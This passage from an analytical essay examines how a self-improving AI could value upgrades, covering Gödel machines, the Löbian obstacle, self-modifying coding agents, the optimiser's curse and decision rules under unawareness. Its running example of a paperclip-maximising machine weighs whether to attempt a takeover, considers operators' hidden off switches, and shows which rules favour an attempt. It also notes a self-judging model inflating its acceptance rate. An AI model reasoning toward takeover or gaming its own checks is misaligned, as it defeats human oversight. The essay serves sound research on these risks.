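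The machine doesn't need to know either utility exactly. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes almost no time to make. It may be easy to prove that this is worthwhile without working out what the rest of the machine's life is worth. For changes like this one, an AI would not have to calculate how much it stood to gain, although Kruel thought it would.

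The machine has to ignore any rewrite it can't prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that the value of some good rewrites will be unprovable for this reason. Other good rewrites will have proofs that take too long to find. The proofs also depend on the machine's axioms about its environment. If it has an axiom that a mine holds metal, but the mine is empty, it can prove that a useless rewrite is worth making.

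### The Löbian obstacle

A different problem arises when the successor also relies on proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, which approve similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward design runs into a problem they call the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

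Suppose agent A takes an action only if proof system T proves that the action is safe. Agent A wants to build agent B, which will follow the same rule using T.

1. A can't predict what B will do, but it can read B's code. It can therefore prove that B will act only when T proves the action safe.
2. A needs to prove something stronger, which is that B's actions really will be safe.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, A needs the principle that whatever T proves safe is safe.
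4. Löb's theorem limits this principle. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can already prove S.
5. A can therefore use the principle only for actions that it can prove safe directly, and for that it would have to know in advance what B will do.

Adding the principle to T as an axiom for every statement would make T inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, the axiom for "0 = 1" would yield a proof that 0 = 1, and an inconsistent system can prove any action safe. Strangely, A can't approve B even if B is an exact copy that acts on its own proofs, as A does. A Gödel machine faces the same difficulty when the value of a rewrite depends on which further rewrites a new proof searcher will accept.

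One of several partial solutions is for A to approve a successor with a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can build one that uses T₉, but the chain ends after ten successors, and each can prove less than its maker. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid this limit by leaving the number of levels unspecified, so that every agent in the chain can use the same system. They consider this a technical workaround that only partly addresses the underlying puzzle, and they leave open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow when it reasons with probabilities.

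A could instead approve any successor B if it can prove that B acts only on proofs in T and builds only successors that do the same. Reading B's code is enough to prove this, but the proof wouldn't show that following the rule leads to good results. The rule also forbids every later agent from changing its logic, even to a better one.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. If A gives B's proofs a 99.9% chance of being right, it doesn't need a theorem that they always are. The paper also sketches basic results about when expected-utility maximisers keep their properties over time, for versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it received its evidence. Reasoning with probabilities means that A needs grounds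 for the 99.9%, and the obvious place to look for them is a record of how such proofs have turned out.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) returns to proof but gives it a more modest role. It proposes that a language model or a person suggest each modification with a proof, which a small, trusted program checks before the system changes. In Amin's demonstration, a programming language can alter its own rule for applying functions. The checker accepted a change that makes "2 3 4" mean multiplication, giving 24, because everything that already worked still gives the same result. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical answer. Such a proof shows that an upgrade leaves certain things intact, which could help with goal preservation, but it doesn't show that the upgrade is worth having.

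### Testing successors instead

In practice, nobody can prove that most changes to a modern AI system will help. Giving a language model a tool for running software tests might improve or worsen its programming, depending on its training. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a test.

Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding code that contains the model's instructions, tools and working routine. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its past tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own scaffold to create a new agent. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agents go on to 200 tasks.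 Every agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The language model and the rules for choosing parents never change.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems from Python software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had found improvements such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. When Zhang and colleagues kept the original agent in charge of all modifications, the gains soon tapered off. The system also did worse without the archive, when each change had to build on the latest agent.

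One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. This supports Littman's point that an AI which learns by experiment has to wait for the results.

### Whether the present score predicts future gains

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself, since changing its scaffold is a coding task. SICA, the system described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), relies on this assumption even more, because it always lets the best-rated agent so far make the next change. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's results give some reason to doubt this assumption. Twice in the line that led to its best SWE-bench agent, a new agent scored below its parent, so a rule that rejected every drop in score would have cut that line off.

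Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well an agent's present score predicts its descendants' performance. After each run, they compared the rating that the system had used to choose parents with the best average score that each agent's descendants had reached. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, where 1 would mean a perfect guide and 0 a useless one. On Polyglot, it was 0.27 for SICA and 0.38 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The present score is therefore a weak guide to future improvement. Noise may be part of the reason, since a score from a few dozen tasks is a rough measure even of present ability.

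Wang and colleagues' Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates an agent by the share of tests that it and all its descendants have passed. Suppose agent A has passed 6 of 10 tests and its descendants 20 of 50, while agent B has passed 4 of 10 and its descendants 30 of 50. A has the better individual score, but A and its descendants have passed 26 of 60 tests in total, compared with 34 of 60 for B and its descendants, so the system is more likely to pick B as the next parent. The choice is partly random so that agents with few tests still get a chance. The rating correlated with later success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after Wang and colleagues had removed the results most directly tied to the outcome they were predicting.

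In a comparison on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved from 40.0% to 56.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% from the same start. The difference is 34 solved tasks against 32, which could easily be luck. The difference in computation was clearer, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent that knew the true value of every family could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent counts and that every test can start afresh. Schmidhuber's machine has a single life in which mistakes are permanent. An agent deciding whether to attempt a takeover would be in the same position, because a failed attempt would probably change how people treat it. It also can't check how an upgrade's descendants perform before anyone has built them.

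*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a successor, uses the archive differently. Before changing its scaffold, an agent can compare its own behaviour on several tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another family. The three papers use different starting agents and language models, so the rows below show what each system gained but don't rank the systems.

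| System and benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin, SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin, Polyglot (all 225 tasks) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley, SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Huxley, SWE-bench Verified (all 500 tasks) | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Huxley, Polyglot | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| Mendel, SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel, Polyglot (60 tasks) | 50.8% | 93.2% |

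Liu and colleagues then took the agents that had evolved on Polyglot and tested them on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The starting agent solved 16.7% of the tasks and the Mendel agent 26.7%. An agent evolved with the Huxley method in the same study had gained 27 points on Polyglot but solved only 13.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, fewer than the starting agent. Liu and colleagues did few independent runs, so this may not be typical of the method. But it shows that a large measured gain on one set of tasks can come with no gain on another.

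### The optimiser's curse

When an agent chooses the upgrade with the best test result, that result tends to overstate the upgrade's value. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, it will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased. This is because the highest estimate is likely to belong to an option whose value was overestimated.

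In their example, which a reference page on the *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85, and this overestimate grows with the number of options.

| Number of upgrades with no true gain | Average apparent gain of the best one, in standard deviations |
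|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 80 | 2.43 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

An agent that tests ten worthless upgrades can therefore expect the best-looking one to seem about 1.5 standard deviations better than nothing. The expected disappointment from this curse shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed some of the paper's simulated numbers but confirmed this result.

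The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which produced 80 new agents. If each had a true success rate of 20% and attempted 60 tasks, the standard deviation of a score would be about 5 points, and luck alone would lift the best score to about 33%. The machine reached 50%, so most of the gain must be real. On Polyglot, though, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the smaller set was probably not just easier, and nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark.

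Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the agent believed beforehand about options of that kind. Let *x* be the measured gain and *σ* the standard deviation of its error. Let *m* be the average true gain of such upgrades and *τ* the standard deviation of their true gains. If everything is normally distributed,

$$\text{corrected gain}=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m)$$

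If *m* is 0 and *τ* and *σ* are both 1, an apparent gain of 1.5 shrinks to 0.75. If upgrades of this kind vary less, with *τ* at 0.5, it shrinks to 0.3. If none of them brings a gain, *m* and *τ* are both 0, and so is the corrected figure. An agent that picks the option with the highest corrected gain should not be disappointed on average, if *m*, *τ* and *σ* are right.

The correction can also change which upgrade looks best. Suppose *m* is 0 and *τ* is 3. A thoroughly tested upgrade has a measured gain of 6 with an error of 2, and a barely tested one has a measured gain of 10 with an error of 6. The corrected gains are about 4.2 and 2, so the agent should choose the thoroughly tested upgrade.

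An agent can also retest the winner on tasks that played no part in choosing it. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) describes such a method, which compares a proposed successor with the current agent on fresh tasks and leaves a margin for differences between the tests and actual use. Neither precaution is part of the definition of expected utility. A maximiser that treats raw test scores as its expectations will systematically overvalue upgrades, and the error grows as it tries more of them.

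### What studies in 2026 measured

All the scores for the Darwin, Huxley and Mendel machines come from the teams that built them. They measure how well the final agent performs, not how good it is at making further improvements. *Hyperagents* (2026), which describes a later version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, reviews the changes that the system made to its own code and concludes that the system was "improving its own ability to improve", though this is also the developers' own assessment.

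Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined how well published studies support such claims. Of the 114 studies they read, 90 describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 60% tested the result on tasks that were not used to select it, and 22% evaluated two or more complete reruns of the process. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the figures for such studies were 45% and 14%.

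A swap test, as Chen and colleagues call it, directly checks whether an agent has become better at making improvements. Researchers give the earlier and later versions of the improver the same starting system and budget, then compare the successors they produce. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver under these conditions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed modifier is useful, but it shows only that letting the improver change helped over the whole run. To show that returns are growing, a study would need repeated swap tests in which the gap between the two versions' successors widens.

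Chen and colleagues also describe cases where the test itself went wrong. In one, a model that judged its own answers accepted more and more of them while its accuracy on a hidden check stayed the same. In another, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task they were for. More testing of the same kind would not have helped in either case, because the errors were all in the same direction. The Bayesian correction above would not remove them either, since it assumes that errors average out to zero.

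*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (June 2026) comes closer to an outside measurement, since it asks coding agents from several developers to build new agents and compares the results with agents that people built. Only 5 of 39 configurations beat the average of the corresponding human-built agent, and 4 of those 5 used Anthropic's Claude models. None fully beat the human-built agents on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, or on SWE-bench. Newer models may do better. The study measures whether AI can match people at one kind of AI research, but not how much AI speeds up research.

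Together, these studies are good evidence that AI can improve the scaffolds around existing models. The LessWrong commenter's argument about a hundred quick improvements depends on each improvement making the next one easier, and the studies contain much less evidence of that.

### From small steps to a large one

An agent that has tested a hundred small changes to its scaffold has a fair basis for valuing the next one. It can estimate *m* and *τ* from its records and measure *σ* by repeating tests. If it uses the same *m* and *τ* for a jump to a new level of intelligence, it assumes that the jump belongs in the same class as the small changes, which its records can't confirm.

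The value of a tested upgrade can vary widely between settings. Zhang and colleagues took the best scaffold that their system had developed with one language model and tried it with two others. On SWE-bench, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but o3-mini's only from 23.0% to 33.0%. An agent that used either result to predict the other would have badly misjudged the upgrade's value.

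A series of small gains may also make a program faster without letting it solve anything new. Lu shows this with a simple program that repairs logical formulas by changing the operators at seven points. It can solve 2,187 different tasks if it may change all seven points, but only 81 if it may change four. With all seven available, trying the repairs one after another took 1,094 checks on average, while a method that learned from its failures took about 10. The learning did not add any tasks to the 2,187, and a program limited to four points will never solve an 82nd task, however fast it becomes. Lu's example involves no trained model, so we can't infer from it how often real AI systems are in this position. But if a higher level of intelligence means solving problems that the present design can't solve at all, as Kruel thought, then a record of faster and faster searches is poor evidence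 about what that level is worth.

Benchmarks also measure only a limited range of capability. If an agent already solves 93% of the tasks on Polyglot, its successor can score at most 7 points higher, however much more capable it is. The score therefore can't be used to tell a slightly better successor from one that could take over the world.

If an agent can't test an upgrade before making it, it has no measurement of the gain, which is equivalent to an infinitely large *σ* in the Bayesian formula. The weight on the measurement is then 0, and the corrected gain is *m*, the average gain that the agent assumed at the start. An AI can still assign a number to an untested jump in intelligence, but that number depends entirely on what it already assumed about such jumps.

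## Probabilities for outcomes the agent cannot describe

A long-standing argument about bets supports the LessWrong commenter's claim that an agent can always assign a probability, but only up to a point.

### What an agent's bets reveal

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1937) identified an agent's degree of belief in a claim with the odds at which it would bet on it. Suppose a ticket pays 100 paperclips if a takeover attempt succeeds. If the paperclip machine would buy the ticket at any price up to 5 paperclips and sell it for anything above 5, it gives success a probability of 0.05, even if it has never calculated one. The statistician Leonard Savage (1954) started from preferences instead of prices. Suppose the machine can bet for the same prize either on the attempt succeeding or on a red ball being drawn at random from an urn of 1,000 balls. If it prefers to bet on the attempt when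 49 balls are red and on the urn when 51 are, its probability of success is about 0.05. Savage proved that when an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits all its choices.

An agent whose probabilities are inconsistent can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the machine will pay 60 paperclips for the ticket on success and also 60 for a ticket that pays 100 if the attempt fails. Exactly one of the two tickets will pay, so the machine spends 120 and gets back 100 whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The Dutch book argument, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, is that an agent whose degrees of belief break the axioms of probability will accept such a set, so its degrees of belief ought to obey them.

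This requirement excludes very few numbers. The two AIs in section 1 that wrote down 0.05 and 0.0005 would be equally safe from a Dutch book. The argument also assumes that the agent has a single price at which it will both buy and sell. Suppose the machine will buy the success ticket for at most 1 paperclip and sell it for at least 20, and will buy the failure ticket for at most 80 and sell it for at least 99. If it buys both, it pays at most 81 and receives 100. If it sells both, it receives at least 119 and pays out 100. Nobody can use these tickets to guarantee it a loss, although it has no single probability of success. The threat of a sure loss is therefore a good reason to avoid conflicting prices, but it doesn't force an agent to have one price for everything.

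### Equal weights depend on the list

An agent that has no idea which outcomes are more likely might give every outcome on its list the same probability. This works for a die, because the faces differ only in their numbers. For takeover, the probability depends on how the agent writes the list. If the outcomes are "takeover" and "no takeover", takeover gets 1/2. It gets 1/5 if the agent instead lists five outcomes: takeover, a failed attempt that humans notice, a failed attempt that they miss, an upgrade that breaks the agent, and an upgrade that changes nothing.

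Suppose takeover is worth 300 paperclips, every other outcome of the attempt is worth nothing, and the safe option is worth 100. With the first list, the attempt is worth 150, so the machine makes it. With the second, the attempt is worth 60, so the machine takes the safe option, even though the second list only adds detail to "no takeover". If the machine instead splits takeover into takeover by force, trade, persuasion and hacking, and leaves "no takeover" whole, the probability of takeover rises to 4/5.

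A trader could exploit this by showing the machine the first list and selling it, for 50, a ticket worth 100 if takeover succeeds. The trader could then show it the second list and buy the ticket back for 20. The machine would lose 30 whether or not takeover succeeded, even though each list gives coherent odds on its own.

The economists Ahn and Ergin modelled agents of roughly this kind in 2010. Karni and Vierø explain in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010) that the probabilities in that model depend on how the events are described, so the probabilities of an event's parts can add up to more or less than the probability of the event itself. People may well behave like this. An agent could avoid the problem by choosing one list and keeping to it, but it would need a reason to choose that list, and an agent that has no clue doesn't have one.

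### Outcomes that are not on the list

So far the machine has been able to name every outcome. In section 2's mine example, though, a more intelligent successor might find a third mine the machine had never thought of. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson call this limited awareness in *Beyond Uncertainty*. They define an agent as aware of a possibility if the agent could take it into account in the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. Someone can be unaware of a possibility because they lack the concept, as early industrialists lacked the concept of a global greenhouse effect, or because it didn't come to mind.

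One of Steele and Stefánsson's examples is a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it won't. She hasn't considered that it might eat native plants instead. They took the idea from a release in Australia in the 1920s, in which the moth did eradicate the cactus. Other introduced species turned out much worse.

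An agent's awareness can grow by expansion, which adds a new possibility, or by refinement, which splits each existing possibility into finer ones. Steele and Stefánsson describe a tenant who is deciding whether to buy a flat and has considered only whether the rent will rise. The tenant's awareness expands if they realise that the landlord might sell, and is refined if they then realise that interest rates might change.

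An upgraded agent could discover new actions as well as new outcomes. Karni and Vierø point out that Columbus could have considered sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not discovering a new continent. People already knew about electricity and explosions before nuclear fission, which gave them a new way of producing both. Unawareness is a more serious problem for valuing an upgrade than for most choices, since part of the purpose of an upgrade is to find things its maker could not.

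The commenter could reply by adding "something else" to the list and giving it a probability too. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that it makes sense in general, because "everything else" has to mean everything in some complete set of possibilities apart from those the agent can name, and it's hard to see how the agent could have access to that set. They also want a theory that covers agents who don't realise their list is incomplete. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the catch-all and argues that becoming aware of something always means drawing finer distinctions within what one already believed. Steele and Stefánsson do accept a more modest version, which covers only what the agent thinks it might have left out.

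The modest version lets the machine assign a probability to "something else", but to calculate an expected utility it also needs to know how good or bad that outcome would be. Take the upgrade from section 1, which had a 30% chance of making 500 paperclips and a 70% chance of making none, against a sure 100. Suppose the machine gives "something else" a 10% chance, lowering the chance of making none to 60%, and let *u* be the average utility of "something else". The upgrade is then worth 150 + 0.1*u*. It is still the better choice unless *u* is below −500, which could happen if the successor might melt down a large existing stock. If the chance of success were 15%, the upgrade would be worth 75 + 0.1*u*, and the machine should choose it only if *u* is above 250.

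Karni and Vierø (2016) show how to fill this gap formally. Their model gives an agent beliefs about how likely it is to discover unknown consequences, and a utility for consequences it can't describe, which may not exist. They derive both from the agent's choices, much as Savage derived probabilities. So *u* can have a value, but that value reflects the agent's attitude to the unknown, not knowledge of what its successor would do. A machine that dislikes surprises will have a low *u*, and one that likes them will have a high *u*.

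### How probabilities change when the list grows

When an agent conditionalises on something it has learned, it rules out some possibilities, and the rest share the probability in their old proportions. Karni and Vierø's reverse Bayesianism applies the same idea when a possibility is added. The new outcome takes its probability proportionally from the old ones, so the odds between the old ones stay the same. If *P* is the agent's probability before its awareness grows and *P*⁺ its probability afterwards, then for any two known outcomes *A* and *B* that exclude each other,

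$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)}$$

The odds of success to failure for the machine's upgrade are 3 to 7. The table shows what happens when the machine becomes aware of a third outcome, which we assume is worth nothing.

| Probability of the new outcome | Success | Failure | Expected utility of the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 135 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 90 |
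| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 15 |

The known outcomes have odds of 3 to 7 in every row, so reverse Bayesianism allows all the rows. But the upgrade is better than the safe 100 only if the new outcome has a probability below one third, and reverse Bayesianism doesn't set that probability. It determines how the known outcomes share the remaining probability, which doesn't much help an agent whose main problem is deciding how likely the unknown outcome is.

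Steele and Stefánsson argue that becoming aware of a new possibility should sometimes change even the odds between outcomes already known. In their example, someone whose partner claimed to be working late sees the partner enter a friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they could be planning a surprise party. This makes an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, although the person had already considered both. Steele and Stefánsson make the same point about physicists who first heard of special relativity, which changed how likely they thought some claims about the speed of light were compared with others.

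Steele and Stefánsson also give an example of refinement. A filmgoer knows that a cinema will show a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. The filmgoer then realises that the difficulty of the language matters. They expect simple language because of what they know about the owner, and they associate simple language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy. A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that the claims have changed meaning, so the old odds don't apply. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, and I think most readers would agree that "they are having an affair" means the same thing before and after someone mentions a party.

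An upgrade could easily produce a case like this. If the machine realises that its operators might have hidden a second off switch, a failed takeover attempt becomes more likely relative to a successful one.

Steele and Stefánsson are more optimistic about agents that *expect* their awareness to grow. An agent can't predict what it will become aware of, but it can learn to recognise the kinds of situation in which it tends to overlook things. If something the agent had not listed decided the result of 5 of its last 20 upgrades, it has a reason to give "something else" a probability of about 25% for the next upgrade of that kind. This record doesn't support the same estimate for a jump in intelligence unlike any of those upgrades.

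### Whether the unknowns cancel out

In a series of posts for effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their resources, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues against ignoring unknown benefits and unknown harms on the grounds that they are equally likely. He disputes the claim that one project has better consequences than another when all consequences count, however distant. A similar argument applies to a machine that cares about every paperclip the universe will ever contain, since most of what matters to it also lies far beyond its experience.

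DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, points out that the possibilities people think of are not a random sample. Someone who likes to act may think mainly of reasons for acting, and an anxious person may think mainly of reasons against it. The possibilities people think of also depend on what they happen to read and whom they talk to. It is therefore unclear what the known possibilities imply about the unknown ones. Someone who discovers a new harm should perhaps expect more undiscovered harms, but DiGiovanni sees no good way to work out how many more. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, adds that if such a discovery should change one's view of the remaining unknowns at all, there was no reason to think their benefits and harms balanced exactly.

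DiGiovanni also thinks the outcomes on the list are too vague to value. "Takeover" covers both a successor that turns everything into paperclips and one that leaves most of the world alone. If these are worth 1,000 and 10, the average value of takeover is 802 when the first accounts for 80% of the probability of takeover, and 208 when it accounts for 20%. When nothing favours one weighting over the other, he keeps both, so an option has a set of expected values instead of one.

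Critics have replied that ordinary decisions face the same difficulties, since nobody can list everything that might follow from taking a job. DiGiovanni answers that being unable to list every outcome matters only if the choice depends on how one arbitrarily fills in the details. He would trust an intuitive judgement about an action when people understand well how it produces its effects and have a record of success with similar actions. An agent making its hundredth small change to its own code might meet both conditions.

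It is harder to say how wide the range should be when the conditions fail. DiGiovanni gives a worked example about AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. He lets its effect on the chance of AI permanently displacing humans range from a reduction of 2 percentage points to an increase of 1. He says these numbers are "pulled out of thin air", so the example illustrates how a choice can become indeterminate but doesn't establish that this one is. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom he quotes, think reasonable ranges are narrow enough that their own case for work on AI risk still holds.

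### A range of probabilities

An imprecise probability is a range or set of probabilities, used where the evidence doesn't justify a single number. Suppose the safe option is worth 1, takeover 1,000 and a failed attempt 0, and the machine can only narrow its chance of success to between one in a million and 0.2. The expected utility of an attempt then runs from 0.001 to 200. An attempt is better than the safe option if the probability of success is above 0.001. The machine's range includes probabilities on both sides of 0.001, so the rule "take the option with the highest expected utility" doesn't select either option.

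*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for such cases. The table applies three of them to the machine's choice and adds two ways of averaging.

| Rule | Value of the attempt | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality: reject an option only if another is better at every probability in the range | 0.001 to 200 | Either |
| Worst case (Γ-maximin): compare the lowest expected utilities | 0.001 | Safe option |
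| Best case (Γ-maximax): compare the highest expected utilities | 200 | Attempt |
| Midpoint of the range, about 0.1 | 100 | Attempt |
| Geometric mean of the ends, about 0.00045 | 0.45 | Safe option |

DiGiovanni adapts a rule called maximality, which adds nothing to what the evidence contains. But maximality permits the machine either to attempt a takeover or to refrain, so whatever breaks the tie decides which it does. A machine that applies the rule carelessly can also end up certainly worse off, because maximality permits it to swap a guaranteed 2 for the attempt and then swap the attempt for a guaranteed 1. DiGiovanni replies that such arguments assume an agent should ignore its past choices and consider only future outcomes. A machine that remembers giving up a guaranteed 2 can refuse to settle for 1.

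With three or more options, maximality can permit one that is never the best. Suppose one bet yields 1 if takeover succeeds, a second yields 1 if it fails, and a third option yields 0.4 for certain. The probability of success could be anything from 0 to 1. At any probability, at least one bet has an expected value of at least 0.5, so the sure 0.4 is never best. But neither bet beats it at every probability, so maximality permits it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast maximality with E-admissibility, a rule that permits an option only if it is best at some probability in the set. E-admissibility excludes the sure 0.4, but the two rules agree on the machine's original choice, because each of its two options is best somewhere in the range.

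Worst-case choice gives the machine a definite answer, but the answer depends only on the bottom of the range. Raising the top from 0.2 to 0.99 would change nothing, while raising the bottom from one in a million to two in a thousand would make the machine attempt a takeover. The rule can also make an agent avoid free information, which is a strange result for a rule meant to decide whether to become more intelligent. Suppose the machine can pay 0.4 for a bet that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads, giving an expected profit of 0.1. It knows nothing about whether an unexplored mine holds metal. Someone offers to tell it, for free, whether "heads" and "metal" agree, meaning that both are true or both are false. If it learns that they agree, its probability of heads becomes the same as its probability of metal, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is now a loss of 0.4, so it declines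 the bet. It would also decline if it learned that they differ, so it would rather not be told.

Averaging the range gives a single probability, so the machine can go back to maximising expected utility. But the two averages in the table lead to opposite choices. The midpoint treats equal differences in probability as equally important, and the geometric mean does the same for equal ratios. DiGiovanni objects that aggregating the range brings back the arbitrary precision the range was meant to avoid, and in this example the machine's decision depends on that arbitrary step.

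This matters only because the range includes 0.001. If takeover were worth 10 million, an attempt would be worth at least 10 and at most 2 million, and every rule in the table would favour it. Imprecision therefore gives limited protection against a large prize. The protection is stronger if the range extends to 0, because worst-case choice would then reject the attempt however large the prize was, and maximality would always permit the safe option.

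### Goals whose terms disappear

The commenter also thought it trivial to assign utilities, which was true for universes with 1,002 and 602 paperclips because the machine has a concept of a paperclip. The philosopher Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, notes that lack of experience can make a utility imprecise, just as lack of information can make a probability imprecise, and that thinking harder doesn't replace the missing experience or information. A more basic problem is that a successor's picture of the world might no longer contain the things its goal refers to.

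De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is the model of the world it uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. The old utility function then assigns no value to any state in the new model.

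He proposes to translate the goal by matching each state of the new model to the states of the old one that it most resembles. If φ(*o* | *n*) is the probability with which new state *n* corresponds to old state *o*, the new utility is

$$U_{\text{new}}(n)=\sum_{o}\varphi(o\mid n)\,U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

A program searches for φ and a translation in the opposite direction that together let each model match the other's predictions as closely as possible. These predictions cover how states change after each action and what the agent observes in each state.

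In the test case, the agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The program searched from ten random starting points, and its best translation was close to the following.

| Cell in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
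|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching cell in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |

The fifth cell gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as it should. This goal is easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached it.

Suppose the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells. That cell is two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, the third cell fits the first description and the fourth fits the second. The translation gives the fourth a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. If its designer had cared about the distance from the left end, this would be a mistake, and no method could have avoided it by studying the two models. The old utility function didn't specify which distance mattered, just as "make ten paperclips" didn't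 specify whether the paperclips had to last.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He suggests that a programmer could have the goal translated into many possible models before switching the agent on. But the programmer would have to specify those models in advance, perhaps as one broad family, and a more intelligent successor may adopt a model that is not among them. A bad translation is another way for the machine to lose its goal in an upgrade, because the successor could copy the utility function perfectly and still apply it to the wrong things. This risk adds to the probability *q* from section 2.

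An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, does this by maximising the reward it receives. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the reward is only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate.

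### Ignorance in a universal agent

AIXI is a useful test of the commenter's claim because it is about as close as possible to an agent that can list every possibility. It considers every hypothesis about its environment that a certain broad class of computer programs can express, and gives simpler ones more weight. No real computer could run it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, December 2025) extends AIXI to agents with almost any utility function over their whole history of actions and observations, instead of only a sum of rewards.

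This agent also has to deal with ignorance. Some of the programs stop making predictions after a while, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance and remove them. The probabilities of what comes next can therefore add up to less than 1. If utility is a sum of rewards, the usual formula adds nothing for the missing probability. With a general utility function, the agent has to decide what the missing probability means.

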